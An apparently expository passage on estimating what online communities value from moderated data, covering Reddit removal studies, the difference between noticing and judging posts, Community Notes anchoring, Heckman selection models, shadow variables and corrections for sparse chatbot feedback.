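Moderators of different subreddits rarely judge the same comment, which makes their standards hard to compare. The researchers therefore trained a separate classifier for each subreddit, using its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed them. They treated comments that at least 96 classifiers marked for removal as violations of site-wide norms. They also grouped the subreddits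 by their predicted decisions, which gave six clusters of 3 to 43 subreddits and left four subreddits that resembled no others. For each cluster, the researchers selected comments that its own classifiers would remove and most others would keep. Software sorted the selected comments into topics, and three people read ten comments from each topic to work out which norm they broke.

| Scale | Norms found | Examples of what moderators removed |
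|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 100 subreddits | 8 | Racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links, criticism of moderators |
| Clusters of subreddits | 21 | Jokes on r/science, r/AskHistorians and similar forums; comments that only say thank you; hostility towards Muslims and immigrants on r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool |
| Single subreddits | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience; arguing with the author on r/creepyPMs |

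The broad site-wide norms are believable, and many subreddits state similar ones in their written rules. The finer results need more caution, because the method could miss a norm that 80 scattered subreddits enforce. Such a norm falls short of the threshold of 96 and doesn't set any one cluster apart. The results therefore don't show that only three subreddits object to hostility towards immigrants.

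The removals also came without reasons, so the collection does not show which norm a comment broke, as *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* acknowledges. The three readers could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined, and some of the norms they named look doubtful. "Excessive hedging" appears as a violation in a cluster of 43 subreddits, but moderators seem at least as likely to have been removing arguments in which people happened to hedge.

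Under one of the eight site-wide norms, moderators nearly everywhere removed opposing political views about Donald Trump, but which views counted as opposing depended on the subreddit. r/The_Donald and r/hillaryclinton ended up in the same cluster. An analyst who pooled their removals would learn that both dislike dissent, but not what either supports.

### Putting the moderators' judgement into words

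Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tried to extract more exact criteria from the same removed comments. Their model splits each training comment into a run of words and the remainder, scores the two parts separately, and combines the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. After training, it can score any phrase in isolation, which yields a table for each subreddit of the phrases its moderators tend to remove. The word "Russian" scored 0.96 on r/politics, where users accused one another of being Russian spies, compared with an average of 0.56 across subreddits. The same swearing scored 0.93 on r/history and 0.51 on r/politics.

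The training data contained equal numbers of removed and kept comments, so these scores are not removal rates. If moderators remove 5% of comments, a score of 0.96 corresponds to a removal rate of about 56%, and a score of 0.56 to about 6%. This adjustment does not change the odds ratio between phrases, for the same reason that a filter that depends only on the outcome does not change logistic slopes.

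The most informative result is that giving ChatGPT a subreddit's official rules didn't improve its predictions of removals overall. Kim and colleagues tested it on comments from 97 subreddits using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed removals and false alarms. ChatGPT scored 0.70 with only the subreddit's name and 0.68 with the rules as well, while a model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81. On r/fantasyfootball the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained model reached 0.82. The researchers' explanation is that most violations are behaviour anyone would recognise as bad, while the more specific criteria often can't be inferred from the rules. The comments were also at least eight years old, and some subreddits may have rewritten their rules since.

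In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of people's judgement anyone could state in words, whether or not a community had done so. For r/Jokes, one of their cases, they had 106,937 posts that moderators removed and 184,774 that moderators kept. They compared three ways of predicting removal on a matched sample of 18,879. Simple programs that checked measurable features put a removed post and a kept post in the right order 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that scored posts against written criteria was right 90% of the time, and a model trained directly on the posts and their outcomes was right 92% of the time. The written criteria therefore captured 40 of the 42 percentage points that the best model gained over guessing, or about 95%.

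That figure is fragile, and Spangher and colleagues themselves call the result unstable. Leaving out just one of the 55 time periods the posts came from changed the accuracy of the stated criteria by 19 points. In a separate robustness check the criteria scored only 70%, which would cut their share to less than half. When five other humour subreddits were pooled, the stated criteria captured about two thirds of the best model's gain over chance, but they captured only about a quarter in a pool of four subreddits about books and stories. Pooling makes these shares look smaller because one set of criteria has to serve communities with different norms, and the criteria did better within single subreddits.

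The two studies are compatible if moderators often apply criteria that can be put into words but are unwritten. Spangher and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 50,000 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, so the ones they used could cover much more than one subreddit's rule page. The researchers attribute the high figure for r/Jokes to moderators enforcing posted norms, but official rules did not help ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that explanation.

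These comparisons can also go wrong because of when researchers collect the kept posts. For most of the nine other subreddits, Spangher and colleagues first gathered kept posts from less than a week but removed posts from eleven months. Their model could partly tell the two apart by references to the news, and its accuracy fell by two or three points after they corrected the sample. Kim and colleagues took kept comments only from October and November 2016, so some of their phrase scores may reflect what people were discussing then.

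### Noticing a post and judging it

Even a perfect model of removals would not be a model of what moderators find unacceptable. They can remove only what they notice, so

P(removed) = P(noticed) × P(judged unacceptable, if noticed)

The removal rate is the share of posts moderators notice multiplied by the share of those they object to, and removal data don't show the two separately. If moderators notice half of all sarcastic posts and object to a fifth of those, they remove 10%. If they notice only a tenth but object to every one, they also remove 10%. The same record can therefore come from moderators who tolerate most sarcasm or from moderators who tolerate none. Missed violations are common enough for this to matter. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that Reddit's moderators removed one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one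 in ten in 2020.

Comparing two kinds of post solves the problem only if moderators are equally likely to notice both. In the invented forum, moderators removed 5% of the approving posts and 30% of the disapproving ones. At least two explanations fit those rates.

| | Approving posts | Disapproving posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 5% | 30% |
| Moderators read everything: noticed / judged unacceptable | 100% / 5% | 100% / 30% |
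| Moderators rely on members' reports: noticed / judged unacceptable | 10% / 50% | 60% / 50% |

If the moderators read everything, they object to disapproving posts six times as often as approving ones. If they rely on reports, they apply the same standard to both, and the difference arises because members report disapproving posts six times as often.

Unlike a rate, a count of removals also depends on how many people break the norm. Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect norms that nobody has thought to violate. It also cannot detect norms that everyone knows and obeys. A rule against posting spoilers might matter most to a community and still produce almost no removals.

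Records of approvals help to separate what moderators notice from how they judge it. If members write 1,000 sarcastic posts and moderators remove 100, a log that also shows 400 approvals implies that the moderators noticed 500 posts and objected to a fifth of them. A log with no approvals suggests that they noticed only the 100 they removed. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, used logs from 49 English-language subreddits whose moderators had chosen to publish them, and compared comments that moderators had approved, removed, or apparently never reviewed.

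Approved comments were closer to removed comments than to unreviewed ones in toxicity, anger and swearing. Many dealt with contentious subjects, and about a tenth discussed moderation itself, often accusing moderators of abusing their power. Members also gave approved comments the highest scores. Comments thus often came to moderators' attention for reasons quite different from the reasons moderators removed them.

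Samory trained simple classifiers to distinguish removed comments from unreviewed ones, with a median accuracy of 74%. Accuracy fell to 58% when they had to distinguish removed comments from approved ones, and they correctly identified only 46% of the approved comments, slightly worse than chance. The classifiers had learned to recognise comments that moderators would look at. Chandrasekharan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also compared removed comments with everything that stayed up, most of which moderators had probably never examined, so their norms and phrase scores are likely to mix what moderators noticed with what they judged unacceptable.

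The 49 subreddits are unusual because their moderators volunteered for public scrutiny and may tolerate criticism better than most. Approval logs also omit posts that a moderator read and found acceptable but took no action on, so these posts look like ones that nobody noticed. The posts that moderators review are not a random sample either. If members report the fiercest sarcasm first, moderators who object to a fifth of what they review would object to a smaller share of the rest. Applying the same fraction to unreviewed posts assumes that those judgements are missing at random.

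Other records fill some of these gaps. A review queue that lists every item put before a moderator would include the decisions to leave something up. Members' reports would show whether disapproving posts in the invented forum attract six times as many complaints. When only a program screens posts, removal doesn't depend on anyone noticing them. The program checks every post, so the removal rate shows how often posts match its rule. To use that rate, researchers need to know which removals were automatic. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could not tell, but Samory used the names in the logs to identify 438 accounts as bots.

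### Whose values removals express

Chandrasekharan and colleagues write that their findings "shed light on what Reddit values, and how widely-held those values are". But they counted subreddits, not people. r/funny, with 19 million subscribers at the time, and r/PurplePillDebate, with 16,000, each supplied one classifier. Agreement among 96 of 100 classifiers is evidence that most teams of moderators share a norm, but it does not show that most users do.

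In at least one case, members plainly disagreed with the moderators. Criticism of moderators was one of the eight things that moderators removed nearly everywhere, and the researchers observe that it came mostly from community members unhappy with how moderators had acted. Those removals are good evidence that moderators dislike criticism, but they suggest that members don't share that dislike.

A removal may instead reflect Reddit's values. Reddit has banned subreddits for breaking its site-wide policies, so moderators may remove a post they don't mind in order to protect their forum. Reddit's staff also remove content directly, and the "[removed]" marker doesn't show whether staff or moderators removed it. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) had to report the two kinds of removal together, as 72,148 of 432,495 comments,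 or about one in six.

A lack of removals doesn't show that the company approves, either. *Incels on Reddit* (Gillett and Suzor, 2021) describes a long history of subreddits that encouraged white supremacy or violence against women, and criticism that Reddit did too little to enforce its own rules. Volunteers moderated those subreddits too, and their removals are evidence of their own standards. r/Incels, one of the 100 subreddits in the 2018 study, no longer exists.

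The law may also explain some removals. Moderators of several gaming subreddits removed links to illegal live streams. They may have cared about copyright, feared legal trouble, followed company policy, or regarded the links as spam. Logs that record who removed a link and why can narrow this down, though a stated reason such as "breaks site rules" doesn't show whether the moderator agreed with the rule.

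### Why ratings need an outside anchor

Some systems try to extract a judgement that belongs to no side. On the social network X, volunteers write short fact-checking notes about other people's posts and rate one another's notes, and a program called Community Notes decides which notes to display. It tries to separate a note's quality from the political sympathies of the people rating it. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone do not contain enough information to do this. They study a model at the core of the program, which in simplified form is

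rating = quality of the note + (ideology of the reviewer × leaning of the note)

Negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right, so reviewers add points to notes that lean their way and subtract points from notes that lean the other way. A reviewer with an ideology of 0 rates on quality alone, but nobody knows in advance which reviewer that is. In the paper's example, three reviewers rate a left-leaning note A and a right-leaning note B.

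| | True values | Neutral point moved 1 to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologies of the three reviewers | −0.5, 0, 2 | −1.5, −1, 1 |
| Quality of note A (leaning −1) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Quality of note B (leaning 1) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratings of note A | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 |
| Ratings of note B | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |

Both columns produce the same six ratings, but A is the better note in one and B in the other. Gamba and colleagues call the choice of a neutral point an anchor. They show that for any two notes with different leanings, some choice of anchor reverses their order without changing any ratings. Adding a constant to every utility in a Bradley-Terry model was harmless because it left the ranking unchanged, but moving the anchor changes the ranking by raising the estimated quality of notes that lean one way and lowering that of notes that lean the other.

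In practice the program returns one answer, because it penalises large numbers to keep its estimates stable. Gamba and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including that quality is unrelated to leaning, this penalty puts the anchor between true neutrality and the reviewers' average ideology. The ranking is then reliably correct only if the reviewers are neutral on average. The three reviewers in the example average 0.5, and an anchor just over 0.1 to the right is enough to put B ahead. If the left-leaning reviewer quit, the average would rise to 1 and the anchor would tend to move further right, even though nobody had changed their mind about either note.

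Gamba and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations, because nobody knows the true quality of real notes, and left out X's additional filters. The size of the error on X is therefore uncertain. The impossibility result does not depend on the penalty or the simulations, but it assumes that ratings follow the model and that a neutral viewpoint exists. Someone who rejects the idea of neutrality can interpret the same mathematics as showing that a platform has to choose whose viewpoint defines quality.

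The anchor has to come from outside the ratings. Experts could label some notes as good or bad, which fixes the anchor at the experts' viewpoint. The anchor could instead be based on signs of quality that don't depend on ideology, such as whether a note cites sources. A platform could also display only notes that both left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers rate highly. Such notes must have high quality and little leaning, so the position of the anchor hardly affects them.

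We can think of a moderator's decision to keep or remove a post as a rating with only two grades. The invented forum's removal rates of 5% and 30% could arise because neutral moderators faced ruder posts from the disapproving side, or because moderators favoured approval when both sides were equally polite. To distinguish these explanations, we might use as an anchor a set of posts whose conduct people on both sides had judged without knowing what the moderators decided.

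### Whether members choose their moderators

Defenders of removal data argue that a subreddit's removals are evidence of its members' values as well as its moderators'. Membership is voluntary, so people who dislike the moderation can leave and people who like it can join. Over time, the moderators' standards should come to match those of the members.

Some evidence fits this account. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* cites earlier research in which newcomers to political subreddits nearly matched the local level of toxicity in their first comments. They may have joined communities that already suited them, or they may have read the forum before posting and adapted to it. In the second case, their comments show what they think the forum will accept, which may not be what they prefer. Newcomers can also influence communities.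 *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) finds that a model in which newcomers and communities influence each other does better than models with one-way influence. However, that study concerns in-group language, and members may change a forum's slang without having any say over its removals.

The removed complaints about moderators are evidence against the reply. If leaving were easy and dissatisfied members usually left, there would be few complaints to remove, yet moderators removed them on nearly all of the 100 subreddits. People may put up with moderation they dislike because a forum is the only large one on its subject, or because their friends are there.

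A more basic objection, which applies even where the reply is correct, is that removals can change who stays. Suppose 300 of the 500 disapproving members of the invented forum leave because moderators keep removing their posts. Of the 700 who remain, 500 (71%) approve, and most of the 700 may be content with the moderators. The removals would then match the majority view of the current members, but only because the moderators had driven away many of those who disagreed. That may be good enough for an analyst studying the current members, but not for one who wants to know what the original 1,000 thought, since they were evenly split.

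A direct test would be to show moderators, current members and former members a sample of posts, including some that were removed, without revealing which ones. If all three groups objected to the same posts, removals could serve as a proxy for the original community's values. If only the moderators and current members agreed, the more likely explanation would be that people who disagreed had left.

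## The view that the filter should be modelled

Reweighting fails when opinions themselves affect what survives. Some researchers accept that they do, and write equations for both the filter and the opinions so they can estimate them together. Surviving posts alone aren't enough to determine the retention ratio, so every method of this kind needs an extra assumption or extra data.

### Heckman's selection model

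The economist James Heckman developed the best-known model of this kind between 1974 and 1979 to study women's wages. Surveys record wages only for women who work, and a woman tends to work only if she can earn more than the lowest wage she would accept. The recorded wages may therefore differ from what women in general could earn.

To apply the model to a forum, suppose that each post gives the proposal a score and that moderators remove some of the posts. The model has an outcome equation and a selection equation:

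score = βx + u

the post survives if γz + v > 0

Here x and z are recorded characteristics, such as how long the author has been a member, and β and γ measure their effects. The terms u and v cover everything unrecorded, so v might include how rude the post is. Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, so each has a bell-shaped curve and a single correlation, ρ, describes how they vary together. This correlation is positive if favourable posts survive more often than their recorded characteristics would suggest, and if it is zero, the scores are missing at random.

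The expected score among surviving posts is then

E(score | post survives) = βx + ρσ × λ(γz), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

In this formula σ is the standard deviation of u, and the standard deviation of v is fixed at 1. Φ(γz) is the post's chance of survival, and φ(γz) is the height of the bell curve at γz. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is φ(γz) divided by Φ(γz), and it equals the average of v among surviving posts with those characteristics. It is 0.11 for posts with a 95% chance of survival, 0.80 for posts with a 50% chance, and 2.06 for posts with a 5% chance. A post that survived despite a low chance probably had some unrecorded feature that helped it survive, and if ρ is positive its score is probably higher than usual too.

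An ordinary regression on the surviving posts leaves out the last term, which is why it gives biased results. Heckman's two-step estimator puts the term back:

1. Use all the posts, including the removed ones, to estimate how the chance of survival depends on z. This gives a value of λ for each post.
2. Regress the scores of the surviving posts on x and λ together. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients are corrected for the filter.

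A coefficient on λ close to zero suggests that the filter does not respond to the scores. Analysts can also estimate both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which is usually more precise but depends just as much on the assumption of a normal curve.

The second step changes when the outcome is a choice between yes and no. The usual approach is to treat βx + u as a hidden degree of support, and to assume that the author approves when it is above zero. Simply adding λ to a model of approval would be wrong, because u no longer follows a normal curve among the surviving posts. Analysts instead calculate

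P(approve | post survives) = Φ₂(βx, γz; ρ) / Φ(γz)

where Φ₂ is the probability, under the joint normal distribution, that the author approves and the post survives. They choose the values of β, γ and ρ that best fit the surviving posts and the removals.

In the invented forum, members wrote 300 posts. Of these, 190 approving and 70 disapproving posts survive, and the other 40 were removed, leaving only a marker. Without any recorded characteristics, the model has three unknowns: the level of approval, the level of survival, and ρ. The counts provide only two independent proportions, so every value of ρ fits them perfectly. The implied approval among the 300 posts ranges from 63%, if all 40 removed posts were disapproving, to 77%, if all 40 were approving.

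### What an exclusion restriction adds

The usual way to find ρ is to use a recorded factor that affects a post's chance of survival but has nothing to do with the opinion in it. Assuming that a factor has this property is called an exclusion restriction, because the factor appears in the selection equation but is excluded from the outcome equation. In a study of wages, the number of children a woman has might be such a factor, if it affects whether she works but not what employers would pay her.

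Suppose moderators leave up 50% of the posts written by day and 95% of those written at night, when most moderators are asleep. The average score of surviving posts is 5.80 by day and 5.11 at night. If day and night posts had the same average score before moderation, the filter caused the whole difference of 0.69. The inverse Mills ratio is 0.80 by day and 0.11 at night, which is also a difference of 0.69, so its coefficient, ρσ, is 1. The average score before moderation was therefore 5.11 − 0.11 = 5.0.

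The answer is reliable only if the exclusion restriction holds. If people who post at night are less favourable, with a true average of 4.5 against 5.0 by day, the same calculation attributes their lower scores to lenient moderation and gives a pre-moderation average of 4.4, which is below the true average for either shift.

An analyst with no such factor has to use the same characteristics in both equations. The model can then separate the filter from the opinions only because λ follows a curve while the outcome equation is a straight line. The curve is very slight. Between survival rates of 30% and 70%, λ falls by 0.66, and at the midpoint it is only 0.03 away from a straight line. *Missing data lecture 14*, a set of course notes on such models, explains that the assumption of joint normality alone identifies the model in this case. If scores really rise quickly during a member's first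 year and then level off, the analyst may wrongly attribute that bend to moderation. If the only characteristic is whether someone is a newcomer, λ takes just two values, which always lie on a straight line, so the two-step method can't be used.

Even with a valid exclusion restriction, the analyst still relies on the normal curve. The figures of 0.80 and 0.11 for the two shifts came from it, and a curve of another shape would have given a different average. D'Haultfoeuille (2008) points out in *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection* that a factor that affects selection but not the outcome does not in general determine the distribution of the outcome. It comes close to doing so when it raises the survival rate to nearly 100% for some posts, because the analyst then has little left to assume.

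### Candidates in moderation

Moderators' hours are easy to record, but people who post at night may live in other countries or have different jobs, and so hold different opinions. Comparing posts that the same members wrote at different hours would remove much of this problem. Hours also matter less if moderators review the night's posts in the morning, because a dataset collected a week later won't include the posts they removed.

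Workload is more promising when it rises for an unrelated reason. A big football match might keep the moderators of a general forum busy elsewhere, so that more posts about the proposal survive that evening. But if an argument about the proposal itself raises the workload, it may also bring in people with unusual opinions, in which case the exclusion restriction fails.

Introducing an automatic filter changes the survival rate of posts overnight, so researchers can compare posts from the days just before and just after. But moderators often introduce such filters because of a wave of unwelcome posts, and members may soon learn to avoid the words that trigger removal. A filter can also change which posts disappear, not just how many. If volunteers removed rude posts and the program removes posts with links, the correlation between opinion and survival may change on the same day, and a model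 with a single ρ would then be wrong.

The most credible candidate is the random assignment of posts to strict or lenient moderators. Suppose a queue randomly sends each of the forum's 300 posts to one of two moderators.

| | Strict moderator | Lenient moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Posts received | 150 | 150 |
| Approving posts that survive | 92 | 98 |
| Disapproving posts that survive | 23 | 47 |
| Posts removed | 35 | 5 |
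| Approval among surviving posts | 80% | 68% |

Because chance decided who received which post, both moderators started with about the same mixture of opinions. The gap between 80% and 68% therefore shows that stricter moderation mainly removes disapproving posts. The lenient moderator's posts also give a narrow range for the original balance of opinion, without assuming a normal curve. Between 98 and 103 of those 150 posts expressed approval, depending on what the five removed posts contained, so approval before moderation was between 65% and 69%, a range that includes the true figure of 67%.

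The same comparison helps with what computer scientists call the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In the standard example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so researchers compare strict judges with lenient ones who receive similar cases. On a forum, members can vote only on posts that moderators leave up, so nobody knows how they would have voted on the rest.

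Suppose that surviving posts have an average score of 36 votes under the strict moderator and 30 under the lenient one. The lenient moderator left up 145 posts and the strict one 115. The 30 additional posts must then have averaged

(145 × 30 − 115 × 36) / 30 = 7 votes

Members liked these posts, which the strict moderator would have taken down, less than the others, but on balance they still voted for them. Such evidence could help distinguish members' values from their moderators'. Using it this way requires assuming that the lenient moderator would have kept everything the strict one kept, which is false if one dislikes rudeness and the other dislikes jokes. The evidence also doesn't show how members would have received the five posts that even the lenient moderator removed.

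Few forums assign posts to moderators at random. Reddit's moderators are volunteers who choose what to look at, so one who removes a lot may simply be dealing with the worst arguments. A company that employs moderators and sends each new item to whoever is free comes much closer to random assignment.

### Posts that nobody wrote

The methods described so far recover the 67% approval among the posts that members wrote, not the 50% among all members. Heckman's method can't recover the 50% from forum data alone, because its first step compares cases that survived with cases that didn't, which requires a record of each missing case and its characteristics. Removed posts may leave such a record, but the 700 members who never posted leave none, so the people who spoke can't be compared with them. Heckman noted that an analyst of truncated data would have to get λ from another source.

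With a membership list, the analyst can treat silent members as censored data. If the list includes joining dates or other characteristics, the analyst can also estimate how these affect posting. But a factor that affects moderation, such as the moderator's strictness, does not explain why some people never wrote anything, so the analyst needs another exclusion restriction for silence. One candidate is whether a member was online on the day the discussion appeared at the top of the page, but it is weak because people who visit every day may well care more about the forum's affairs. Silence and moderation may also relate to opinion in different ways, and the model would then need a selection equation for each.

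The same problem can arise with posts that were written and then deleted. If the marker left behind doesn't name the author, the analyst has no characteristics to use in the first step.

### The dispute over the normal curve

Objections to selection models go back at least to Little's *A Note About Models for Selectivity Bias* (*Econometrica*, 1985). Much of the later argument concerns collinearity, which arises here when λ is almost a linear function of the characteristics already in the outcome equation. The regression then can't separate their effects, and small chance variations in the data can change the estimates a lot.

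Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies of the two-step estimator and strongly recommended checking for collinearity before choosing a method. Maximum likelihood is preferable to the two-step estimator if there is no collinearity, but if there is a lot, an ordinary regression on the observed cases may be the most robust choice, even though it ignores the filter.

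That advice is sensible for a survey of a few hundred people, where an unstable correction can add more error than it removes. It is less helpful for a dataset of a million posts, where nearly all the error in an ordinary regression is bias. With that many posts, even a slight bend in the data is measurable, but researchers can't determine whether the filter caused it by collecting more posts.

Health economists have proposed another alternative, the two-part model, which estimates separately whether people spend anything on medical care and how much they spend if they do. It requires no assumptions about hidden outcomes. This suits medical bills, because somebody who never sees a doctor has spent nothing, but a silent forum member still has an opinion, which the analyst wants to know.

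Defenders of selection models replied that critics had misunderstood some of the problems. Leung and Yu (2000), in *Collinearity and two-step estimation of sample selection models*, traced the sources of the collinearity, found what they called "critical misconceptions and deficiencies in the literature", and tested remedies. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, found in simulations that one common test for selection bias can be unreliable when collinearity is severe, while the likelihood-ratio test still detects the bias well. But they also found that maximum likelihood can make errors that don't follow a normal curve look like severe selection bias. Better tests therefore deal with the collinearity but not with the more basic worry that the errors may not follow a normal curve.

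Sometimes neither the exclusion restriction nor the normal curve is needed. *Another Look at the Identification at Infinity of Sample Selection Models* (D'Haultfoeuille and Maurel, 2009) proves that a model can be identified if selection stops depending on recorded characteristics as the outcome becomes extremely large, a condition that analysts can test. This may be reasonable for wages, since almost anyone would accept a job at a high enough salary, but it helps little with approval and disapproval, which have no extremes to examine.

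Forums raise a further difficulty because different communities remove different opinions. Praise for Trump, for instance, was at risk of removal on r/hillaryclinton but not on r/The_Donald. According to *When outcome heterogeneously matters for selection*, an article in *Applied Economics*, Heckman's estimator is inconsistent in such cases, so more data would not correct its error. The article develops generalised versions that removed the bias in simulations. An analyst can use them only after recognising which characteristic, here the subreddit, affects which opinions are removed.

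### Shadow variables

An exclusion restriction requires a factor that affects whether a view survives but not the view itself. D'Haultfoeuille argues that such factors are hardest to find when the outcome, here the view, drives selection. He proposes looking instead for a factor that is related to the view but has no further connection with survival once the view is accounted for. Later work calls this a shadow variable.

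One of d'Haultfoeuille's examples is a survey that asks whether people have recently taken drugs, which users may refuse to answer because they have. Local drug prices affect how many people take drugs, but they probably don't affect whether a given user or non-user is willing to answer. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015) gives an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, in which teachers' assessments were often missing but every child had a parent's report. The parent's report roughly indicates what the teacher thought, but it probably had no influence on whether the teacher returned the form, apart from what the two opinions had in common.

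Suppose everyone who joined the invented forum had to answer a question about a related policy. Of the members who approve of the current proposal, 80% said yes, and so did 30% of those who disapprove. The analyst doesn't know these percentages, but can look up how the people whose posts survive answered and how many members gave each answer overall.

| | Said yes on joining | Said no on joining |
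|---|---|---|
| All members | 550 | 450 |
| Surviving approving posts | 152 | 38 |
| Surviving disapproving posts | 21 | 49 |
| Members with no surviving post | 377 | 363 |

Let a be the number of missing approvers for each one whose post survives, and b the same ratio for disapprovers. If the earlier answer is a valid shadow variable, a and b are the same in both columns, which gives two equations:

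152a + 21b = 377

38a + 49b = 363

Multiplying the second equation by 4 and subtracting the first gives 175b = 1,075, so b = 6.14 and a = 1.63. The 190 surviving approvers then represent 190 × 2.63 = 500 members, and the 70 surviving disapprovers represent 70 × 7.14 = 500. The calculation gives the correct answer without using a normal curve or any information about who stayed silent or why.

A more intuitive method gives the same result. The surviving posts show that 80% of approvers and 30% of disapprovers said yes on joining. Among the 740 missing members, 51% did. Only a mixture of 310 approvers and 430 disapprovers gives 51%.

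This method also avoids the obstacle that stopped Heckman's, because it does not require a record for each silent member. The analyst needs only the totals of 550 and 450, which might come from the company's statistics or a census. It also doesn't matter whether a view went missing through silence, moderation or departure, because a and b cover all the losses together. Like reweighting, though, the method fails for opinions that never survive.

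### The same answer used in two ways

Among surviving posts, 88% of those by members who said yes on joining express approval, as do 44% of those by members who said no. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the membership gives an approval rate of 68%, whereas the shadow-variable calculation gives 50% from the same data. Reweighting assumes that the loss of posts depends on the recorded answer and not on current opinion, while the shadow-variable method assumes the reverse.

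The data can sometimes show that the second assumption is wrong. In the forum used earlier to explain reweighting, newcomers were less likely to appear, whatever their opinion. If an analyst treated length of membership as a shadow variable, the equations would give a = −2.25, a negative number of missing approvers. No filter that depended only on opinion could have produced those counts. D'Haultfoeuille emphasises that this is an advantage over assuming that data are missing at random, which the data can't refute.

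The equations can give a sensible solution even when the assumption is false. Suppose that disapprovers who said yes on joining feel torn and post less, so that only 10% of their views survive instead of 14%. The equations then give 56% approval instead of 50%, and nothing in the result looks suspicious. The error is larger when the shadow variable is a poorer guide to opinion. If 60% of approvers and 40% of disapprovers had said yes, the same violation of the assumption would have given 64%.

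If the same share of both groups had said yes, the two equations would be identical and have infinitely many solutions. There is also no unique solution when the shadow variable takes fewer values than there are opinions. If some members are undecided, there is a third ratio to find, but a yes-or-no question still gives only two equations. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, count five unknowns and five equations when the opinion and the shadow variable each have two values, and confirm that a two-valued shadow variable can fail to give a unique solution when there are three opinions. An opinion measured on a continuous scale needs a continuous shadow variable and further conditions. Shadow variables too weak to give a unique answer can still narrow the range of possible answers.

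It can be hard to find a variable that is closely related to opinion but otherwise unrelated to survival. Chen and colleagues propose having a language model read records that exist whether or not a customer leaves a rating, such as transcripts of customer service conversations, and judge whether the company solved the customer's problem. They warn that adding a customer's history or demographic details may improve the prediction but also reveal who tends to leave ratings, which would break the assumption. On a forum, a language model might estimate members' opinions from what they wrote elsewhere. People who write a lot elsewhere probably write more on the forum too, so the analyst would have to adjust for how much they write.

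Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen say that d'Haultfoeuille's most flexible estimator needs unrealistically large samples to adjust for more than a few characteristics. Their own estimators rely on simpler models and still work if one of two components is wrong. However, the component that describes how strongly loss depends on the opinion must be correct, and this component is another form of the retention ratio.

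### Outside knowledge of response rates

When no exclusion restriction or shadow variable is available, the analyst can supply rough knowledge of the filter directly. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers. They used a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a satisfied user. They sorted the questions into 18 topics and discarded the ones that fitted none, which were about half. This left 10,232 answers, of which 62% were satisfactory. They then hid most of the scores by simulating users who often don't respond. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, and the ratio differed between topics.

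| Method | Assumption about response rates | Estimated share satisfied (true share 62%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | The same for everyone | 26% |
| Reweighting by topic | The same for everyone within a topic | 36% |
| One pair of rates | Depend on satisfaction but not on topic | 85% |
| Separate rates, little prior knowledge | Depend on both | 30% |
| Separate rates, outside knowledge | Depend on both, and roughly known | 55% |

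All the statistical models without outside knowledge, including one not in the table, missed the truth by 22 to 33 points in this test. They missed because the analyst knows only how many answers on each topic received a thumbs-up and how many a thumbs-down, but has to estimate three unknowns: the share of satisfied users, the rate at which they respond, and the rate at which dissatisfied users respond. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, with 42 thumbs up and 84 thumbs down. Those counts would fit exactly if 60% of users were satisfied and 7% of them responded, compared with 21% of the dissatisfied. They would also fit exactly if 30% were satisfied and 14% of them responded, compared with 12% of the dissatisfied.

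Using the same pair of rates for every topic gives enough equations, with 36 counts for 20 unknowns. In effect, this treats topic as a shadow variable, one related to responding only through satisfaction. That assumption was false in the simulation, and the estimate was 22 points too high. Testing each model on held-out data exposed this mistake, but it barely distinguished reweighting by topic, which was 26 points off, from the much more accurate model with outside knowledge.

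That model assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with considerable uncertainty about both figures. Morandi and Viswanathan also varied the strength of the bias, from none to a ratio of 30 to 1. The model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the raw average's error rose from 2.5 points to 43. (The paper's abstract gives 25 instead of 2.5, apparently a misprint.) When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, outside knowledge made the estimate worse, because the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there. Its error was then 12.5 points.

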